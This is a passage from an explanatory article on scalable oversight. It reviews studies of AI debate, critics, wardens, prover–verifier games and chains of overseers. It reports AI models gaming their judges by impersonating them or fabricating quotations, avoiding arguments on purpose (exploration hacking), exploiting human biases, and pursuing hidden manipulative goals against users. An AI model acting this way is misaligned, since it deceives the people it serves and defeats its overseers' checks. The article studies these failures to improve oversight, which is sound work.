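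The judge also matters for two of the other claims. A developer measures skill at debate by who wins, so a system that has learned to hack the judge will look like a skilled debater. Because training continues during use, the judge has to stay reliable as the research moves on to questions that neither the judge nor the developer has seen.

Showing that the system is good at debate also requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Training can reward only the arguments that a debater tries. If a debater never tries the argument that would expose a certain lie, training won't teach it to use that argument, and its opponent will keep winning with that lie. A system might avoid such arguments deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking.

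How good the judge has to be depends on how well the setting tolerates mistakes. A research group can repeat an experiment if a report turns out to be false, but a single wrong decision about a dangerous action might be irreversible. In a forum post with the same title, Buhl and colleagues limit the sketch to internal use of a system that is not extremely superhuman, though they have ideas for extending it to higher stakes.

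Honest debaters could also cause harm that this safety case doesn't address. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still disclose information through the transcript that it should have kept private.

UK AISI, where Buhl and her colleagues work, expects theoretical guarantees to be only one part of a safety case, alongside tests of how models behave and what happens inside them. Existing experiments don't yet provide that empirical evidence for this sketch. UK AISI notes that two of the best-known studies of debate, both from 2024, used protocols similar to the original one, not the newer kind in which debaters assign probabilities.

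## Does debate protect weaker judges in practice?

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where the judge also hears only one side. Researchers normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

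A judge who does better with debate than with consultancy has gained some protection against a dishonest adviser, but might do better still by ignoring both debaters. For the refund code, a debate is worth holding only if a reviewer who reads it makes fewer mistakes than they would with the code alone.

The early experiments gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story, so part of it came from debaters finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested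 debate without a hidden text, and judges did not consistently do better with it than when they answered alone.

### People judging AI debaters

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each participant gave an initial verdict, questioned the AI over three rounds, then gave a final one. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in consultancy one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

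Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

The size of that lead depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The detailed results of Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. A roughly even mix gives the 60% above. By the same figures, a consultant that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have left judges more accurate than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how honest the system is, and much less useful when the system is usually right and says what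 it believes.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, so that judges would start with weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked the statement they believed, read the debate, and picked again.

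Their five experiments with people produced 507 decisions. In the main test of debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 92 judges giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. A group that starts low by bad luck will tend to improve even if its members only guess again, so the 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. Two other groups, which also read a debate before discussing it with others, started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points from reading, though neither gain was statistically significant. Combining all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to about 59%, which is probably a better estimate. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because groups of about 92 and 80 people could easily finish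 at 57.6% and 48.8% by chance.

After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. These confident judges made up only 28% of the pool, so an overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would need another way to settle most cases.

### Winning on presentation

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a debater deliberately plays on a judge's biases, which the experiments above did not. It used 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story. In 64 of the debates, one side's argument also targeted a known human bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. Each of the 369 participants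 judged one debate without having read the story and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of manipulation, which overall moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of each kind were between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is therefore good evidence that presentation matters, but it doesn't show which kind of manipulation matters most.

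The 8.6 points come from selected debates. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers tried it on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. That selection may have made the effect on people larger. But training would also select for arguments that move the judge, so the selected debates may be closer than a random sample to what trained debaters would write.

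This effect is similar in size to the gains of roughly 7 and 10 points that people got from debate in the other two studies. If it carried over to those tasks, a dishonest debater who used such methods against an opponent who didn't could cancel most of the benefit. The study doesn't show what happens when both sides use them, as one would expect two copies of the same trained model to do.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The evidence that speaking order caused this gap is weak, because the order was fixed for each story. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, and those may have been easier. If speaking order did cause the gap, it would seem to be a much larger problem than the manipulations. On a simple average of the two figures, judges were right only about half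 the time. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the study can't show whether debate helped.

Some judges seemed to resist manipulation better than others. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to watch for manipulation and look for physical evidence might help, but the study didn't test this. Judges also answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, and they may have found it easier to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

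### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, first by using their human data to calculate how groups would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy to 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any arrangement they tried with people.

Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. After reading it, individual judges in those experiments were already right about 61% of the time. Majority voting added about one point, and weighting by confidence added about four. If three judges of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time.

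Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues assembled panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start from a true belief about the subject and others from a false one. In panels of three, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

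Panels that mixed different models did better than panels of a single model. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement, which fits the theoretical point that extra jurors don't help when they share the same errors. But the mixed panels also had different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. The judges were also told to hold a belief but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and some of their switching may reflect how they handled those instructions.

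A shop that wants a jury for its refund code should therefore collect each member's verdict before any discussion. If it also wants discussion, the evidence favours using different models and not forcing them to agree.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers would like AI judges to benefit from debate too, but the results here are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without telling them what to believe, using the same debates that people had read:

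| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate looks helpful only when compared with consultancy. The model's first answers were 84.4% accurate, and consultancy lowered its accuracy to 76.6%. Its accuracy was about two points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be chance, but still lower than that of its first answers.

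Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. In their version of debate, a stronger model writes an answer and argues for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then marks the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same but has no critic. Neither setup requires a model to defend an answer it considers wrong, so forced dishonesty doesn't weaken the baseline.

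The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see each problem in full. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are correct.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points | Judge checked the answer itself: consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself: debate |
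|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

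The last two columns come from a review of cases where the judge reached the right verdict. They record how often the judge worked through the answer instead of summarising what it had read.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. In the two that didn't, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. Those two judges also checked less once a critic was present. They tended to report the critic's objection as another opinion, even though they could have tested it. For the refund code, the critic would help by noticing that nothing stops two simultaneous requests, but the judge would still need to check that part of the code.

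Where debate helped, it mainly reduced false acceptances. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the three judges that gained from debate gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. On programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help as much as debate did, which suggests that the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more computing power. A developer who needs one verdict per answer could therefore use one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

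However, the critics in this experiment had not been trained to win. The three judges that gained finished within three points of the critic's own score, so a developer could have done almost as well by using the critic's verdict directly. The judge would be worth including if the critic were dishonest, because the judge could reject bad objections. Dishonest critics matter most for oversight, and a rebuttal might be more useful against them.

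The explanation also rests on only five pairings, and the researchers found it after seeing which ones gained. They can't separate the critic's advantage from the general ability of the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Gemma's results fit that description, since it was right 72% of the time on its own but only about half the time after reading debates.

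### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in who judged, what the judge lacked, and what the researchers compared debate with:

| Study and judge | Task | Judge's disadvantage | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | COVID-19 claims | Debaters had reference sources | 10 points better | 7 points better |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Unfamiliar science and technology | Less knowledge | Higher, but could be chance | About 10 points better |
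| Carro and colleagues, AI models | Same statements | Less general ability, sometimes only slightly | No clear difference for the one model tested | From 6 points better to 25 worse |
| Elasky and colleagues, AI models | Programming and logic | Less ability, but full access to the problem | 7 to 16 points better in three pairings, no gain in two | Better in the same three pairings |
| Liu and colleagues, people | Detective stories | Hadn't read the story | Not tested | Not tested |

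One reason for the conflicting results is that, as with one-sided arguments, a judge who is already accurate has more to lose from listening. Among the people with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected about 43% of wrong verdicts and overturned about 13% of right ones. If a judge's starting accuracy is q, those rates give:

change in accuracy = 0.43(1 − q) − 0.13q

A judge who starts at 48% accuracy, like the people in Carro and colleagues' study, would gain about 16 points, while one who starts at 85% would lose about 5. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about three-quarters. All the large AI judges in the study started above that, so a debate that helps people could easily hurt them. GPT-5.2 gained anyway, so it was better than the human judges at separating good corrections from bad ones.

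The judges' prior knowledge is another part of the explanation. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack, and less when it has to change a belief. The large AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Human judges mostly hadn't, and neither had the judges in the hidden-story experiments. Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles show that debate can also help a judge who has all the facts, if the critic is better than the judge at checking them.

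Carro and colleagues tentatively propose that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. But human judges benefited from debate even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 on these subjects was presumably large. The researchers didn't vary the gap while holding other things fixed, so the proposal remains a guess.

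These debates also lack most of the structure that the theory relies on. Debaters write a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, and nobody has to narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this looser kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Results from free-form debate don't confirm the theory's guarantees or show that the structured versions would fail.

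### Training with debate

In the experiments so far, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Debate was meant to be a training method, and training could make debaters more helpful to the judge or better at fooling it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early positive result. After a model trained by debating copies of itself about stories, the judge became more accurate. Earlier attempts at training had not produced a significant improvement.

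In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate can prevent judge hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

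In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received the remaining 0.25. A third version used an answer key to reward correct answers, to show roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

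| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is small and less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this figure treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

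The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to win over the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial, even though nobody had changed the judge. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer.

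A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its best point, but a developer without one would see only the rising reward and would probably keep training. The two-point difference therefore understates debate's value when there is no answer key.

The judge still made mistakes, and the critic learned to cause some of them. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The political persuasion experiments suggested that length mattered with human judges too.

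Even with the limit, critics learned to object to nearly everything, because they got no reward for agreeing. The researchers had told them to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. Some of their objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The errors got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and training under the weakened judge then reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with only a critique. This may explain why rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, since a reply matters more when the critic has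 learned to bluff and the judge can't check its claims alone.

Kenton and colleagues also compare their results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with false objections, and this exploitation grew worse during training. Kenton and colleagues say the starting model had almost mastered those problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and the model had more to learn about both solving and criticising.

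Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is unreliable on any single answer, but right answers still earn a reward four times as often as wrong ones (20% against 5%), so training still favours them. If the same judge had to approve each of the shop's code changes, it would block most of the good ones.

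The studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Both teams found that critics learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and Kenton and colleagues found a restraint that worked on the problems they tested.

Other changes to the training did not work as well. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, as RLHF often does, led to faster hacking than the baseline. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and critics that didn't train alongside the solver did not improve on the baseline. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained agents on the newer prover–estimator version of debate, using questions about long texts. They describe misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

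Another result from Kenton and colleagues bears on whether debate will keep working as models improve. When they trained on a smaller set of problems, the model's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that the same weakness in a judge may show up on every question, while each question needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, training on a few problems where the judge can be fooled could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

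They also used the answer key to train critics. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Identifying the correct verdict was evidently easier than convincing this judge of it, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because they rarely changed. A judge that seldom changes its vote therefore removes some of the advantage that debate is meant to give the truth.

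All of these training results come from tasks with a definite right answer. Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a model could be rewarded for reaching it by bad reasoning. They expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from only plausible ones when the question is subjective, such as whether a refund policy is fair. Developers have no answer key for such questions and would most like to use debate on them, but these are also the questions on which it is hardest to measure whether debate works.

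## What else can help a weaker overseer check a stronger system?

Debate needs a judge who can follow an argument between two systems. In a simpler arrangement, a person can question a single system or look things up before deciding whether to believe it. The best-known evidence for this approach is the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable chatbot scored higher than the chatbot did alone and higher than they did without it.

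### People who defer to the model

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts of that trial and suggests a less encouraging explanation for part of the result, which is that many participants answered the exam-style questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. On these questions, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. Hard questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern fits this explanation without proving it. On the trial's other task, which used long stories that nobody had time to finish, conversation length made no difference.

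Deferring in this way can beat both the person and the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), compared with 70% for the model and 55% for the person alone, guessing among four options on the rest. But they haven't caught a single error on any question they couldn't already answer. If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, then:

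gain over the model alone = k(1 − m)

The gain disappears as k approaches zero, which is the situation that scalable oversight is meant for.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that were too hard for most participants, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted freely with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it 69%. People who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

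The main experiment gave 106 British freelancers much more time. They answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, estimated again, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

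The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants could have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers and skipping the research, which took each of them about 16 hours.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but it seldom led them to reject a wrong answer they had accepted. Many took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote that they could have put their confidence at 100%.

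Some increase in confidence was reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 minutes of research finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should become about 80% confident. A much larger increase would be a mistake, because the search would probably have missed an error.

GPT-4's search suggestions were poor at exposing its own errors. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong and thought only 39% would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The figure was 55% for those the model had marked as high priority. A different model might have suggested better searches, but the experiment didn't test this.

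GPT-4 had this effect without arguing with anyone, because people knew it was usually right. Asking them for their own estimate first did not prevent it. The participants were laypeople and the methods were simple, so experts with proper tools might do better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than open consultancy from a leading model.

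### Training answers to be checkable

If people can't check a system's answers, a developer can try to train the system to give answers that are easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, decides whether to accept them. Rewarding the prover for acceptance alone would encourage judge hacking. The developer therefore uses problems with known answers, rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and trains the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The developer can also have a prover write wrong solutions designed to be accepted, which can give the verifier harder examples to train on.

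For the refund code, a successful prover might replace the 1,000-line change with short functions and group together all the code that locks a customer's record. The code would do the same job, but a reviewer could find the line that matters.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check when short of time. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) studied when the games' stable outcomes amount to valid proof systems. Amit and colleagues (2025) trained models to convince a fixed, human-written verifier that questions the model about every answer. The verifier must reject false answers from any prover, however it was trained, so the training affects only how often the model gets its correct answers accepted.

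A learned verifier offers less protection because it is still vulnerable to judge hacking. Training it on problems with known answers also may not prepare it for problems that nobody can solve. A developer would need to measure how often human readers accept wrong solutions, because a clearer style could make those solutions more convincing as well as make correct ones easier to check.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

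In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, a weaker model labels a set of cases and the developer trains a stronger model to reproduce the labels. The developer hopes the stronger model will infer the intended task from the labels and do it better than the weaker model does. If the weaker model labels the cases without reading anything the stronger model wrote, the stronger model has no chance to persuade it.

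The supervisor's mistakes still matter, especially when they follow a pattern. Suppose a weak model labels refunds as valid or invalid and gets 20% of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, it labels every recognisable kind of refund correctly 80% of the time, and a strong model that learns the usual label for each kind could be right almost always. But if the 20% is made up of every refund on a gift card purchase, the usual label for that kind is wrong, and a model that learns the labels perfectly will repeat its supervisor's mistakes.

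A more capable model may be better at detecting such a pattern, so it could copy systematic mistakes more faithfully than a less capable one. This is an argument from how the training works, not an experimental result. A developer can't judge success by how well the strong model matches the labels, because a model that has learned all the mistakes would match them best.

Persuasion can also enter through the labels, if the supervisor labels written answers and tends to approve confident ones.

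### A private warning

A developer can also leave the strong system as it is and give the person an adviser. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests such an adviser, a second model called the warden that reads the person's conversation with the AI system. After each message from the system, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private warning. It can't block anything, and it doesn't see the system's private reasoning.

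Their preregistered study had 120 participants, some with a warden and some without. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a programming agent could read, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with high broker fees. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

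The adversary got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario it was 19 points, which could be chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as manipulation. In the investment scenario, it reinforced some people's worry about losses and cast doubt on sound advice about expected returns. Some of the other errors were less harmful. For example, people who refused access to a folder often offered to share just the files the agent needed.

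Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a share x of conversations involve an adversary, the warden prevents 35.0x bad decisions per 100 conversations and spoils 8.6(1 − x) good ones. The two are equal when x is about 20%. Below that share, a warden like this one would do more harm than good unless a manipulated decision does much more damage than a missed opportunity. If it does ten times as much, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%.

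Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of them without a warden. A weak warden, no more capable than the user it was protecting, cut this to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%, so most of the protection didn't require a capable warden. Instructing the simulated users to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. The rate of good decisions with honest assistants fell by 14.8 points, a larger drop than with people.

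These adversaries were ordinary models following instructions, and one trained against the warden might learn to persuade both the warden and the user. The user study also can't separate the effect of the warden's advice from the effect of users' knowing that something is watching for manipulation.

### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

A warden leaves the person to decide whom to believe. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to spare a weak judge that decision. Two strong models that gave different answers look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers.

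The test used 620 difficult questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the judge decided | Accuracy with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from each adviser | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
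| After disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

A judge choosing at random between the advisers' two answers would have been right 50% of the time, so debate gave these judges essentially no help. Disagreement resolution did much better. But the stronger adviser in each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2, was right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion. A judge who knew which adviser was usually better could therefore have done slightly better than with disagreement resolution by always choosing that adviser's initial answer.

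The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers agreed on the right answer, and in roughly a third of cases they agreed on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was initially right 63.6% of the time, but after it talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right only about 38% of the time.

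This also explains why the method helps some judges and hurts others. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. A stronger judge can learn from an open disagreement, but loses that information when the advisers settle it themselves.

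Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and they argue that a dishonest one would threaten debate and disagreement resolution equally. But a dishonest adviser seems to be a greater threat to their method, disagreement resolution. A debater can't give up its position, so the judge always hears an objection. In disagreement resolution, if a dishonest adviser persuades its partner, the judge hears no objection and accepts the answer they agreed on. The test also left out questions on which both advisers started with the same wrong answer, where there is no disagreement to resolve.

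### Counting checks instead of arguments

Zhang and colleagues go furthest in discounting persuasion. They treat a conversation between a person and an AI system as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. The person can ask for as many explanations as they have time for, but only a passed check brings them closer to accepting the claim, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection.

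A check counts only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the system says. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it properly. Assuming the worst, that a botched check always passes, a false claim passes with probability at most:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the system adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

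The method works especially well for checking a matrix product. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones by hand is slow. If the system claims that A × B = C, the person can pick a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less arithmetic than computing A × B. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time, so q is ½. Five perfect checks would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of letting a wrong product through.

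In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort. The five checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. The corresponding figures for direct multiplication are 6.2% and 93.8%. If the targets are to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true ones at least 90% of the time, only the five small checks are guaranteed to meet both. The result depends on the assumed error rates, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat easier.

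The method suits other tasks badly. Suppose a system claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and a person repeatedly checks one at random, doing so properly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, q is 0.99 and q̄ is 0.991, so the person needs more than 300 passed checks to reach a score of 20. They would almost certainly make a mistake during those checks, and any mistake could lead them to reject a correct schedule. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, and would miss the broken requirement only 1% of the time if the person's mistakes were independent.

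Nobody has yet tested the method with people. A person's average success rate can't establish the guarantee, which needs a value of c that holds against every possible reply, including accurate replies that the system words to make the check harder.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated conversations in which one AI model questioned another without the prescribed checks or the evidence score. Questioning a stronger model helped only when the questioner could tell a good reply from a bad one. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

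### Chains of overseers

Even if an overseer can check only systems slightly stronger than itself, a series of small steps might make it possible to check a much stronger one. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues calculate when such a chain should work from their Elo ratings for games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it.

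They take each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers, and estimate how skill at each game depends on it. They expect skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as its rating increases, and level off once it plays as well as the game allows. A chain of overseers succeeds only if each one wins, so its success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

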